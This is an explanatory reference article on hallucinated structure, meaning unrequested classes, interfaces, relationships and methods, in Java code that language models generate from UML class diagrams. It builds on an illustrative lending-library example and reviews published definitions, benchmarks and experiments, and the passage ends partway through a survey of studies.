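# Hallucinated Structure in Code Generated from Designs

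## What does it mean to turn a design into a program?

Before programmers write a large program, they often describe what parts it will have and how those parts connect. This description, called the design, may be a diagram, a formal model or structured text. Programmers used to turn a design into working code themselves or use special-purpose generators that follow fixed rules. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now do this too, and the programs they write sometimes contain a class, interface, relationship or method that is not in the design.

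Many such additions are unavoidable because no design spells out every line of a program. Others, called hallucinated structure, have no basis in anything the language model received. They are classes, interfaces, relationships or methods in the generated code that the specification neither states nor requires. The specification is everything the model received, including the design, that defines what the program must be or do.

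### Reading a class diagram

The best-known notation for such designs is the class diagram, which is part of the Unified Modeling Language (UML). The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, publishes the UML standard. The example throughout is a small lending library, whose design has three classes: Member, Loan and Book.

A class describes a kind of object. When the library's program runs, it holds one Member object for each person with a library card and one Loan object for each borrowing. In the diagram, a class is a box with its name at the top. Below the name, the box may list attributes, the data that every object of the class holds, and then methods, the things an object can do or work out (called "operations" in UML). The library design lists no attributes and only one method, isOverdue, which is in the Loan box.

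Lines between the boxes stand for relationships. The simplest is the association, which means that objects of one class can have links to objects of another. The library has two associations, from Member to Loan and from Loan to Book. The multiplicity at each end of a line is the number of objects that may take part. The common multiplicities, as Fowler (2003) explains in the *Class Diagrams* chapter of *UML Distilled*, are 1 (exactly one), 0..1 (one or none) and * (any number, including none). A member of the library may have any number of loans, each loan belongs to one member and concerns one book, and the same book can appear in many loans over time. No line joins Member to Book, so finding out what a member has borrowed requires going through the loans.

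Diagrams also have text forms, which suit a language model better than a picture does. In PlantUML, a widely used one, the whole library design comes to this:

```
class Member
class Loan {
  isOverdue(): boolean
}
class Book

Member "1" --> "*" Loan
Loan "*" --> "1" Book
```

The arrowheads mean that the program should provide access in one direction, from a member to their loans and from a loan to its book.

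UML has stronger relationships that this design does not use. Composition is an association in which a part belongs to a whole, and in UML 2.5 (OMG, 2013), deleting the whole deletes its parts. Inheritance, which UML calls generalization, makes one class a kind of another, so the specific class inherits the general one's attributes and methods.

An interface is a named list of methods that a class can declare it provides. According to Oracle's *Chapter 9. Interfaces*, part of the Java language specification, a Java class must declare that it implements an interface; having all the right methods is not enough. Adding an interface to a program therefore takes two deliberate pieces of code, the interface itself and a class's declaration that it implements the interface.

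### From the diagram to Java

Most of these elements have a customary form in Java:

| Element of the design | Mark in the diagram | Usual form in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Box | `class Loan { ... }` |
| Attribute | Line of text in the box | Private field, often with a getter and a setter |
| Method | Line of text in the lower part of the box | Method |
| Association to one object | Solid line, multiplicity 1 or 0..1 | Field: `Book book` |
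| Association to many objects | Solid line, multiplicity * | Field with a collection: `List<Loan> loans` |
| Composition | Solid line with a filled diamond at the whole | Usually the same field as for an association |
| Inheritance | Solid line with a hollow triangle at the general class | `class Novel extends Book` |
| Interface | Box with the label «interface» | `interface Printable { ... }` |
| Implementing an interface | Dashed line with a hollow triangle at the interface | `class Book implements Printable` |

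A getter is a short method that returns the value of a field, and a setter is one that changes it.

Some parts of a design match code only loosely, associations most of all. Java has no such concept, so a translator has to build one out of fields. Akehurst, Howells and McDonald-Maier (2006), in *Implementing Associations*, examined ten tools that generate Java from UML. All ten turned associations into fields, and five also wrote getters and setters. Only three handled two-way associations correctly. If a car has an owner and the owner has a list of cars, the two records must agree, but a pair of ordinary fields doesn't ensure that. Only one tool gave composition its proper effect on the code. Someone reading the Java afterwards often cannot tell whether the designer drew an association or a composition.

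Diagrams also leave things out on purpose. Fowler writes that designers normally omit getters and setters because a reader can infer them, and that they almost never draw the collection that holds the "many" end of an association. In one of his examples, the diagram shows an order line's price as an attribute, but the code has no price field and calculates the price on request by multiplying the product's price by the quantity. He says there is "no hard-and-fast correspondence between the UML and code". Under the OMG standard, a reader cannot infer anything about the multiplicity in the underlying model from a diagram that doesn't show it.

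A working program always contains more than its diagram. Elaboration is the detail that the design leaves out but any working implementation has to supply, such as a constructor (the code that sets up a new object) or the list that implements an association. The next section covers the harder question of where elaboration stops and error begins.

### Two kinds of translator

In model-driven engineering, developers use fixed rules to generate code from designs. This branch of software development is decades older than language models. Its practitioners call a formal design a "model", but from here on, "model" on its own will mean a language model.

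A rule-based generator fills in templates, which are pieces of program text with gaps in them. For example, it prints the word `class`, the name and a pair of braces for each class in the design, and a field, a getter and a setter for each attribute. *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an Employee class. The template produces the getters and setters, but it can't produce the body of a method that should compute a bonus for long service, because the diagram gives the method's name but not its logic. The generator instead writes the first line of the method and a body that only reports an error.

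Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026), in *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, describe the same limit in a more ambitious tool, the Merlin Prototyper. Merlin generates a complete, running application from a class diagram and charts of the states each object can pass through. The application follows the design's classes, associations and states but contains no business logic.

Rule-based generators can also add structure that is not in the design. Merlin supplies a user interface and a database layer. The generator of the Eclipse Modeling Framework (EMF), which He and colleagues use, adds factories for creating objects and normally writes a Java interface for every class, whether or not the designer drew one. One of the tools that Akehurst and colleagues tested turned an association among three or more classes into a separate class.

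But a person wrote each of these additions into a template, so each appears the same way wherever the template applies. *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* (2026) describes this process as completely deterministic, meaning that the same design gives the same code. Such a generator could never produce a class called LibraryItem from the library design, because the name is in neither the design nor any template.

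A language model has no templates. It writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the code so far, and a sampling procedure picks one of them. The probability of a whole program, with tokens t₁ to tₙ, is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, ..., tₙ | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × ... × P(tₙ | input, t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁)

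The design enters this formula only as part of the input, to the right of the bar. It shifts the probabilities, often very strongly, but rules nothing out. Suppose the model has just written `class Book`. To follow the library design, it should continue with an opening brace. But `extends` is also correct Java at that point and common there in existing programs, so it keeps some probability even though the design gives Book no parent. If the sampling procedure picks `extends`, the name of a parent class has to come next, and the program must define that class somewhere or it will not compile. Sampling settings can cut off the least likely tokens, but they rank tokens by probability, not by whether they match the diagram.

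He and colleagues combine both translators in one system. EMF's templates produce the skeleton of the program, and a language model fills in the method bodies. They turn on a setting named suppressInterfaces to stop the template generator from writing an interface for every class. They also prompt the language model to repair compilation errors "without introducing new types, fields, and methods". The generator's code enforces the setting, but nothing forces the model to follow the prompt, though it probably will. As a firmer safeguard, an ordinary program copies the finished methods back into the skeleton, together with any new imports and helper methods, and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

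Kazai, Osei and colleagues (2025) made a similar request in *Model Transformations Using LLMs Out-of-the-Box*. They gave 99 class diagrams to ChatGPT-4 and to Modelio, a rule-based tool, and told ChatGPT-4 not to write getters, setters or comments.

A language model can write code that templates cannot. Given a sentence about how the company rewards long service, it can write the bonus calculation. To do so, it must add details that the diagram does not contain, and the same tendency to add can produce a superclass that nobody wanted.

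How closely a generated program appears to follow its design depends partly on how this is measured. Calamo and colleagues had language-model agents rebuild eight Merlin applications with newer technology and ran tests derived from the original designs. Merlin's own output always passes these tests. In the first run, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rebuilt applications passed 821 of 825. This is good evidence that the designed elements survived the translation, but little evidence about whether the agents added anything, because tests based on the elements of a design would not normally check for classes outside it.

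Language models also accept inputs that are much less exact than a diagram, such as prose requirements, a description of an API (the list of requests that a service accepts and the replies it gives), or an existing repository (the collection of files that make up a software project). A coding agent working in a repository reads and edits files and runs commands until it judges its task done. Prose seldom names the classes a program should have, so the model must choose some itself, and in a repository the existing code is part of the specification. Both make it harder to say what counts as an addition. The example starts from a class diagram because additions are easiest to identify there.

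### The library in Java

The program below is an example, invented for this reference, of what a language model might return for the library design. Comments mark the structure that has no counterpart in the design, except for routine detail.

```java
import java.time.LocalDate;
import java.util.ArrayList;
import java.util.List;

abstract class LibraryItem { }             // added class

class Book extends LibraryItem { }         // added: "extends LibraryItem"

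interface Notifiable {                     // added interface
    void notify(String message);           // added method
}

class Loan {
    private final Book book;
    private LocalDate dueDate;

    Loan(Book book, LocalDate dueDate) {
        this.book = book;
        this.dueDate = dueDate;
    }

    Book getBook() { return book; }
    LocalDate getDueDate() { return dueDate; }

    boolean isOverdue() { return LocalDate.now().isAfter(dueDate); }

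    void renew() { dueDate = dueDate.plusDays(14); }    // added method
}

class Member implements Notifiable {       // added: "implements Notifiable"
    private final List<Loan> loans = new ArrayList<>();
    final List<Book> books = new ArrayList<>();         // added association

    List<Loan> getLoans() { return loans; }

    public void notify(String message) {   // needed only for Notifiable
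        System.out.println(message);
    }
}
```

The program contains everything in the design: the three classes, the association from Member to Loan (the list `loans`), the association from Loan to Book (the field `book`), and Loan's isOverdue method. The constructor, the getters and the due date are routine. The design never mentions a due date, but isOverdue needs one to compare with today's date. Java provides empty constructors for Member and Book.

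The rest of the code has no basis in the design. LibraryItem is an abstract class, so a program can create objects only of its subclasses, and Book is now one of them. Notifiable is an interface with one method, notify, and Member implements it. (The method takes a message because every Java object already has a notify method without parameters. No class may override that method, and Oracle's specification makes it an error for an interface to redeclare it.) Loan has gained a renew method, with a renewal period of fourteen days that the library did not choose. Member has gained a direct association to Book, in the list `books`. Nothing in the code keeps that list consistent with the loans, so a member could appear to have a book for which no loan exists.

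The program compiles and passes a sensible test of isOverdue, which expects "true" for a loan that was due yesterday and "false" for one that is due tomorrow. It would also pass this test without the marked additions. The compiler checks the code against the rules of Java and the test checks one method's behaviour, so finding the additions requires comparing the code with the design. A later section includes this comparison and its scores.

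## When does an addition count as hallucinated structure?

Suppose the model had written the body of isOverdue as `return dueDate.isPast();`. The line reads naturally, but the program would not compile because Java's date class has no isPast method. The invented Notifiable interface does compile, because the model declared it and made Member implement it. People call both errors "hallucination", but they differ in kind. The call to isPast is a factual error because it relies on a method that does not exist. Notifiable is a faithfulness error because it exists and works but departs from the specification.

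Declaring an interface in code creates it, whereas mentioning a nonexistent politician in a news summary does not create him. Later lines that use the interface are then correct. If the model also implements what it invents, checking the code against existing libraries will not reveal the invention.

### Additions that happen to be true

Researchers in automatic summarisation met this problem first. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent information in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. In one of their examples, a system summarised an article about candidates for mayor of London and correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. They call a correct addition like this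 a factual hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles, and they found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues still argued for accepting additions that are true and improve the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much hallucinated content was true and could supply useful background.

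The renew method in the library program is like the year 2016. It looks natural because many libraries let members renew loans, but general facts about libraries don't determine what this program should do. The design describes one particular program, perhaps for a library that forbids renewals. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), whether an addition counts as hallucination depends on the expected scope of the output. In translation or faithful summarisation, any content without a basis in the input is unwanted. Generating code from a design is only partly like that, since the classes and relationships should come from the design but most of the logic has to come from elsewhere.

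Intrinsic errors occur in code too. *From What to How* (2026) describes a model that changed the inheritance in a design it was given, making Author, Reviewer and CoChair direct subclasses of User. In the resulting program, a user can have only one of those roles. This single substitution produces both hallucinated structure (the new inheritance relationships) and an omission (the arrangement they replaced). Another model implemented an operation from the design but renamed it `calculateTotalArtworkPrice`. A comparison by name would also record an addition and an omission there, though only the name had changed.

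### What the published definitions cover

Most definitions of code hallucination would not cover Notifiable. Some equate hallucination with failure. *CodeTD* (2026) defines it as code that does not solve the problem in the prompt, which functional tests can check. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, includes code that does not run and code that runs but does not meet the functional requirements. Neither definition covers an unrequested class that leaves the required behaviour intact.

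The term "schematic hallucination", from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticForge*, sounds closer to the subject. They define it as the violation of at least one structural constraint:

|{c ∈ C(G) : violates(y, c)}| > 0

Here y is the generated code and C(G) is the set of constraints that their system extracts from a graph of the repository. These include constraints on argument types, the number of parameters and access to private members. Notifiable satisfies all the constraints, so the count stays at zero.

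In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) study static analysis, which examines code without running it. They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, they take the facts to be existing libraries, APIs and any context the user provides. A class diagram is such context, so Notifiable could count as a departure from the facts. But they also describe hallucinations as code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed, and Notifiable does exist. Their measurements are narrower than their definition and would not count Notifiable, because they cover four kinds of Python error (missing attributes, failed imports, wrong types and missing modules) and a working class triggers none of them.

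*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a code hallucination as an "explicit semantic conflict" with the requirements, the surrounding code or real-world knowledge. It separates hallucination from ordinary error, since hallucinated code may work and wrong code may contain no hallucination. It also excludes incomplete implementations, because doing part of a task does not directly contradict the request. By the same reasoning, doing more than the task does not directly contradict the request either. The paper's only category for surplus code is "useless statements", which never run or have no effect on the output. The list `books`, which nothing fills, might qualify. The renew method would not, because it does something when another part of the program calls it.

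*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines code that six models wrote for 230 tasks from real Python projects. Conflicts with the task's requirements were the largest group, making up 43.53% of hallucinations. The paper divides violations of functional requirements into wrong functionality and missing functionality, with no category for extra functionality.

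*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 60 papers, gives the broadest definition. It defines code hallucination as plausible output that relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements". Notifiable fits this definition because the context does not support it. The review then sorts hallucinations along three dimensions. Factuality concerns knowledge of languages and libraries, and code fails on it by, for example, calling a linear regression function that NumPy does not have. Faithfulness concerns the task, and a model fails on it if it writes bubble sort when the user asked for merge sort. Compatibility concerns the environment, as when code needs a newer version of a library than the one installed. Notifiable belongs under faithfulness, but none of the subtypes there (violated functional requirements,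 violated non-functional requirements and faulty logic) describes a working class that nobody requested.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, distinguish hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code while keeping the library, algorithm or theorem it rests on. A quicksort with a wrong boundary is an ordinary error, because quicksort is real and the boundary can be corrected. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because that module does not exist and the debugger would have to import something else. They acknowledge borderline cases, such as when a model chooses a real API that is wrong for the purpose. They treat this as an error if the API could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the API lacks.

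The perfect debugger would find nothing to fix in Notifiable. The program has no bug, and deleting the interface would not change the libraries or the logic. The verdict could change if the model also wrote "this code follows your diagram exactly", because Dasu and colleagues count code that runs but comes with a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation. This type made up 43% of the hallucinations they found. But the hallucination would then be in the model's sentence, and removing that sentence would fix it without changing the interface. Their test suits the problem they studied, which was whether models refuse requests that no code can satisfy. It was not designed for cases where the model meets a feasible request but adds extra parts.

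One reason for these gaps is that running the code cannot verify hallucinated structure, which makes it harder to label reliably. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in code, leaves out every type that running the code cannot verify. It explains that labelling these types would need project-specific tests, judges of whether two programs mean the same thing, or human raters, all of which make the labels less reliable.

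*RealBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives models requirements together with UML designs, reports generated code that includes unnecessary features and omits important required ones. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, separate unsupported classes or interfaces from unsupported relationships, and they accept an element only if a passage in the requirements supports it. However, they study the step from text to diagram, and a program needs far more detail than a diagram.

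### Why some additions are unavoidable

No design is complete, so whoever writes the program has to make decisions that the designer did not make. This is a serious argument against calling any of these additions errors. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) make the same point about program behaviour in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, where they say that the model has to decide any constraint the user leaves open. They had 72 participants write and revise Python programs with a language model. When participants had to spell out constraints, edge cases, exceptions and things the program must not do, failures from unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%. Even these detailed specifications left some gaps for the model to fill. The study measured failures in hidden tests and did not count added classes.

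Human programmers also write code that isn't needed to pass tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used developers' own changes to real projects as a baseline. Judged by the projects' tests alone, 33% of the units of code in those changes were unneeded, but a stronger check reduced this to 3%. If all code that isn't needed to pass the tests counted as hallucinated, so would a third of the units in the developers' changes.

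The argument shows that some additions are unavoidable, but not that a particular one was. A design is a set of commitments: there will be a Loan class, a loan will concern one book, and other code will be able to check whether a loan is overdue. The `dueDate` field helps fulfill the last of these. The renew method creates a new commitment, because other code can now call it and deleting it later would break any code that does. Such a commitment is "public" in the sense that code outside the class can depend on it, whether or not the method has Java's `public` keyword.

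An addition is hallucinated structure if it doesn't help implement any element of the specification. If it does help implement an element but commits the program to more than that element needs, the excess is hallucinated structure. Otherwise, the addition is elaboration.

A specification "needs" an elaboration if something has to do a certain job and the elaboration is one reasonable way of doing it. A set could replace the list of loans, and a setter could replace the constructor's parameter, so almost no addition would pass if every implementation had to contain it. Custom also matters. *From What to How* describes writing a getter for each attribute as a general principle for turning class diagrams into code. Although a getter is visible outside the class, Java programmers expect one for each attribute in the design.

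### Sorting the library program

| Addition | What it helps to realise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `loans` and `getLoans` | Association from Member to Loan | Elaboration |
| `book` and `getBook` | Association from Loan to Book | Elaboration |
| `dueDate` | isOverdue | Elaboration |
| Loan's constructor | The one book that each loan must have, and isOverdue | Elaboration |
| `getDueDate` | Nothing directly | Elaboration by custom only |
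| `LibraryItem`, and Book's inheritance from it | Nothing | Hallucinated class and relationship |
| `Notifiable` with its method, and Member's implementation of both | Nothing | Hallucinated interface, relationship and methods |
| `renew` | Nothing | Hallucinated method |
| `books` | Nothing that the loans do not already record | Hallucinated relationship |

The getter for the due date is the hardest elaboration to justify. No other class needs to read the date, and the convention of adding getters applies to attributes in the design, which doesn't include a due date. A strict reviewer could reasonably delete the getter.

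Java requires Member's notify method only because of the interface, which is itself an addition, so the method has no better basis in the specification than the interface has. The eight elements marked as additions in the program result from four decisions: to generalise Book, to add notifications, to allow renewals and to store a member's books directly. Notifications account for four of the eight, so someone who counts elements would rate that decision four times as bad as adding the renew method, which is hard to justify.

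### Harder cases

A private helper method is usually elaboration. Suppose `isOverdue` called a private method `daysLate` and checked whether the result was above zero. The design does not mention `daysLate`, but the method helps to realise `isOverdue`. Code outside `Loan` cannot call it, so a programmer could rename it without affecting that code. If nothing called `daysLate`, it would realise nothing and would strictly count as hallucinated structure, though it would be harmless.

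Whether a design pattern that the team always uses counts as hallucinated depends on what the model received. Many teams write a repository class for each kind of stored object, such as a LoanRepository that saves and retrieves loans. (This is different from a code repository, which holds a project's files.) If a coding agent can see BookRepository and MemberRepository in the existing code, it has good reason to write LoanRepository when asked to store loans. If nothing it received shows the convention, the same class is a guess, even if it happens to be right, like the correct year in the London summary. Zhang and colleagues use a broader standard, counting violations of security, performance and style requirements as hallucinations even though task descriptions usually omit them. That is sensible for judging code quality but less suitable for judging faithfulness, because it holds the model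 to instructions that nobody gave it.

A specification can also set how much freedom the model has. One prompt in a benchmark by Seibert (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling*, tells the model to write the multiplicity "0..*" wherever the text gives none, and to use inheritance "if necessary". A default multiplicity then follows the specification, even though it is absent from the domain description. An inheritance relationship that the prompt permits can still lower the score, because the benchmark scores each diagram by its match to one reference diagram. A stricter prompt in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) forbids the model to add functionality beyond the listed requirements, so adding renew would violate an explicit instruction.

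An interface added for testability is harder to judge because it may be good engineering. The isOverdue method reads today's date from the computer, and a test may need to control that date. A model might therefore add an interface DateSource with one method, today, and pass an object of that type to Loan. If the specification requires tests on fixed dates, the program needs some way to set the date. DateSource is one way, although Java's standard library already has a Clock class for this. Without that requirement, the interface is hallucinated structure. The test described earlier doesn't need it. "Hallucinated" means only that the interface has no basis in the specification, and a reviewer may well decide to keep it.

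Error handling often adds no structure. A line in Loan's constructor that rejects a missing book creates no class, interface, relationship or method, and it enforces the design's rule that each loan concerns exactly one book. Such checks can still be excessive. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined agents' working changes that were longer than the human solution, and the two language models used as judges blamed overly defensive code in about 20–30% of them. This finding concerns length, not added structure, and most of that code may be checks inside existing methods. A new class called LoanLimitExceededException would add structure. It would also contradict the design, because it assumes a maximum number of loans and the design allows a member any number.

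Relationships that domain knowledge implies are the most contested. Everyone knows that library members borrow books, and the design itself implies a connection between the two classes:

borrowed(m, b) ⇔ there is a loan l with member(l) = m and book(l) = b

Maynez and colleagues do not count something as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the source. By that standard, the connection between Member and Book is legitimate. The list `books` is still hallucinated structure, because it stores the connection separately from the loans and can contradict them, and the formula rules out such contradictions. A method that computed a member's books from the loans would be unrequested, but it would always agree with the loans and would not add a relationship.

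Researchers apply opposite standards to classes that the requirements do not state. In one of the cases that Rahmanian and colleagues annotated, the requirements for a movie shop say that the shop orders a movie when it is not available. The model proposed the classes Supplier and RestockOrder, and the annotators counted both as unsupported. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (Liang, Liang and Wang, 2026) compares models' diagrams with experts' diagrams for three systems, including an online movie service. The experts had included seven "implicit" classes, derived from domain knowledge or unstated business rules, and ten "management" classes for needs such as permissions, logging and exception handling. The requirements stated none of these classes, yet Liang, Liang and Wang treat their absence from the models' diagrams as a weakness. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1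 produced none of the management classes, and o1-preview produced one.

So a model could lose credit in one study for inventing a Supplier and in the other for not inventing an Administrator. Liang and colleagues reasonably ask whether a diagram is complete enough to build from, but their criterion measures agreement with an expert's judgement, not with the specification. The ban on unsupported classes is also hard to apply. The movie shop's requirements mention ordering unavailable movies, and a program has to record such orders somehow, so RestockOrder arguably realises a stated requirement. Supplier is harder to justify, because nothing in the text says that the program must keep information about whoever sells the movies to the shop.

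Trained annotators also find this line hard to draw. Rahmanian and colleagues write that their annotators had to tell unsupported inferences from "legitimate elaboration". Two people separately marked 40 of the model's written reasoning traces. Their agreement, where 100% means they marked exactly the same instances, was 80% when they compared the reasoning with the prose requirements and 94% when they compared the finished diagram with the structure planned in the reasoning. Checking a program against a class diagram is more like the second task, since both the program and the diagram name their parts explicitly. Agreement might be higher for that task than for checking code written from prose, although Rahmanian and colleagues did not test this.

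## How often do models add structure that the design lacks?

In the experiments closest to this question, language models left out or altered parts of a design far more often than they added parts. The scoring explains some of that difference. Several research teams checked only whether each element of the design appeared in the program, so an invented interface had no effect on their scores. Finding an addition such as Notifiable in the library program requires checking each element of the program against the design.

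### A comparison that reveals additions

In a 2025 experiment with ChatGPT-4, Kazai and colleagues started with a public collection of 93,608 UML-related files. They removed duplicates, broken files and files over 200 kilobytes, which left 99 usable class diagrams in XMI, a text format that modelling tools use to exchange diagrams. They used Modelio, the rule-based tool, to translate each diagram into Java, then gave ChatGPT-4 the same file and asked it to generate the corresponding program.

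A file-comparison tool then marked every difference between the two programs. The researchers read through them and dismissed the harmless ones, such as differences in capitalization or the order of elements. An extra class in ChatGPT-4's program would show up as clearly as a missing one.

On the first attempt, 67 of the 99 programs matched Modelio's. For the other 32, the researchers sent ChatGPT-4 a list of its errors and asked it to generate the program again. This produced 21 more matches, and a second round of correction produced another 5, for a total of 93 (94%). The researchers counted a program as a match if it had no significant differences from Modelio's, so two thirds of the first programs had no extra classes, interfaces, relationships or methods, except perhaps some that the researchers considered harmless.

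They logged 367 errors over the three rounds:

| Error | Count | What happened to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 222 | Altered |
| Incorrect `extends` | 60 | Unclear |
| Missing class | 31 | Omitted |
| Missing attribute | 28 | Omitted |
| Missing enumeration or enumeration instance | 14 | Omitted |
| Missing interface | 5 | Omitted |
| Missing parameter or constructor | 3 | Omitted |
| Wrong name or enumeration instance | 3 | Altered |
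| Extra attribute | 1 | Added |

(An enumeration is a type with a fixed list of possible values.)

Omissions make up 81 of the 367 errors, or 22%. Only one error is plainly an addition, and it is an attribute, which falls outside the definition of hallucinated structure. The log has no entries for extra classes, interfaces or methods.

Three in five errors are wrong types. Typically, ChatGPT-4 wrote a single object where the design called for a list, or gave an attribute Java's general type `Object` instead of `String`. In the library example, the list error would turn `List<Loan> loans` into `Loan loan`. The association would remain, but its multiplicity would be wrong because a member could have only one loan at a time.

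The 60 incorrect `extends` errors are harder to interpret because the category could cover several mistakes. A class might have a parent when the design gives it none, as Book does in the library program. It might have a different parent from the one in the design, which is both an addition and an omission. It might also lack the parent it should have, since the log has no separate category for missing inheritance. So anywhere from 0 to 60 of these errors could be invented inheritance relationships. Even if all 60 were, the 81 omissions would outnumber them, but only because 28 of the omissions are attributes.

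These counts cover errors from all three rounds, so a mistake that survived a correction could appear more than once. Inheritance errors were among the most persistent, and more than 40% of them remained after the corrections.

The experiment also gave ChatGPT-4 little reason to add anything. The prompt forbade getters, setters and comments. The diagrams came with no description of the software's purpose, and the Java programs were meant to be skeletons for later completion, so the model did not have to work out what the methods should do. Finding only one extra attribute is good evidence that ChatGPT-4 could copy a structure without embellishing it, but weak evidence about how much it would add while writing a complete application.

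Kazai and colleagues also list some additions among ChatGPT-4's strengths. When a diagram lacked information such as an attribute's name, the model sometimes inferred it correctly.

### Scores that ignore additions

In *Toward a New Era of Rapid Development*, Antal, Vozár and Ferenc (2024) gave GPT-4-Vision, an OpenAI model that accepts images, pictures of 18 class diagrams and asked for Java code. Ten diagrams had a single class and eight had several. They tested each diagram with three prompts in turn. The shortest only asked for code from the image, the next summarised the program in a sentence or two, and the longest described its purpose in detail.

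The researchers scored the 54 resulting programs by hand. They gave each program one point for every class, attribute, method and relationship it reproduced from the diagram. They gave further points for correct visibility (whether other classes may use an attribute or method), for modifiers such as "abstract", and for methods with at least a partial body. They then divided each program's total by the maximum for its diagram.

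The average score was 88.25%, which Antal and colleagues describe as the share of diagram elements for which the model produced at least partially correct code. This average gives every program equal weight, and more than half of the diagrams had only one class. The published scores average about 98% for single-class diagrams and 76% for the others. Pooling all the points, so that large diagrams count for more, gives 77%.

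No rule deducts points for extras. Under this scheme the library design is worth seven points: three for the classes, two for an isOverdue method with a body, and two for the associations. The program would score seven out of seven with or without LibraryItem, Notifiable, renew and `books`.

Antal and colleagues noticed while reading the code that GPT-4-Vision often wrote getters and setters that were not in the diagram. When told that email addresses follow the usual format, it also wrote a setter that rejected any address without an "@". Neither addition is serious, since getters and setters are customary in Java and the email check added no structure beyond the setter.

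In one program with several classes, the model turned an ordinary class into an interface, replaced its attributes with abstract methods, and connected the interface to the rest of the program through a relationship that was not in the diagram. This is hallucinated structure, but the program could lose points only for the missing attributes, not for the invented relationship. The paper describes this case as one instance and gives no count of similar ones.

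In the same program set, GPT-4-Vision was given a diagram of classes with names like BClass and CClass. It left most of them out and wrote a comment that the others would follow similarly. That program earned 28% of its points, the lowest score in the experiment.

A more elaborate score has the same gap. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *OODEval*, asked 29 models to draw class diagrams from written requirements for 50 systems, and compared the results with reference diagrams. Their formula pairs elements of the two diagrams in whatever way gives the highest total similarity, and then divides by the size of the reference:

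score = (1/n) × (highest total similarity of the matched pairs)

Here n is the number of elements in the reference diagram. If the reference has three classes and the model draws those three and two more, the three pairs match perfectly and the score is 1. The extra classes don't lower the score, and they can even raise it, because each one is another candidate for a match. A model that omitted Book but added LibraryItem could receive partial credit because the two are similar.

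Xiao and colleagues state that the formula ignores extra elements. They checked it against instructors' marks for 940 student designs and found a correlation of 0.59, higher than for the three existing measures they tried. The best model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 0.864 overall, with 0.886 for classes but about 0.77 for both methods and relationships. These scores measure how much of the reference a model reproduced and how closely, so a diagram could score well and still contain many unsupported classes.

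*Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026) reviews 64 studies from 2023 to 2025, most of them about producing or analysing diagrams. It lists hallucinated elements among the common limitations but gives no overall rate. Some of the studies measured completeness, which additions do not affect, while others reported precision, which falls with each unmatched addition.

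### Tasks that require the model to add something

When a design leaves gaps for the model to fill, the total amount of generated structure is hard to interpret. In *LLMs as Code Generators for Model-Driven Development*, Cheon (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite most of an existing Sudoku app in Dart, a programming language for mobile apps. The model received class diagrams in PlantUML and rules in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), a formal notation for conditions that a diagram cannot express. One rule requires the board's size to be a square number of at least 9. The full design contained about 450 lines of OCL.

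The generated code had 78 methods and 517 lines, against 82 methods and 575 lines in the handwritten version. Both had the same number of classes in each of the app's three libraries. This makes large-scale invention unlikely, but a program could have the right number of classes while missing a designed one and including an invented one. The comparison was also with the handwritten app, whose programmer had made additions too, such as private helper methods. GPT-4o avoided these helpers, probably because it kept closely to the explicit design, Cheon suggests.

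GPT-4o added parts that the design had left out, such as constructors and classes that other classes depended on. It wrote them in full when it had enough context and as placeholders otherwise. Most of these additions are elaboration, because the program could not run without them. It is less clear whether the model added the isConsistent method that Cheon describes in the generated Board class. The published diagram of the game's core puts isConsistent in the class for a single square, but the model worked from a refined design that extended the diagram's classes, so the Board method may have come from that design. The paper does not include the element-by-element comparison that would show whether it did.

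Cheon acknowledges that Sudoku is a well-known game and may have been in the model's training data. A design with hundreds of lines of formal rules also leaves fewer gaps than most. The result, from one app, shows that a model can follow a design closely under favourable conditions.

Rouabhia and Hadjadj (2025), in *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams*, gave nine models the sole task of adding methods to a diagram that had none. The diagram described a waste-recycling system with 21 classes and 17 relationships. The models also received 21 use cases, which are structured, step-by-step accounts of how people use the system. Each model produced ten expanded diagrams in PlantUML, and the 90 diagrams contained 3,373 methods.

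The prompt required each method to carry out one business action from the main part of a use case, with a comment naming the use case and the action. The models could add methods only to existing classes, and could not add technical methods such as `save()` and `display()`.

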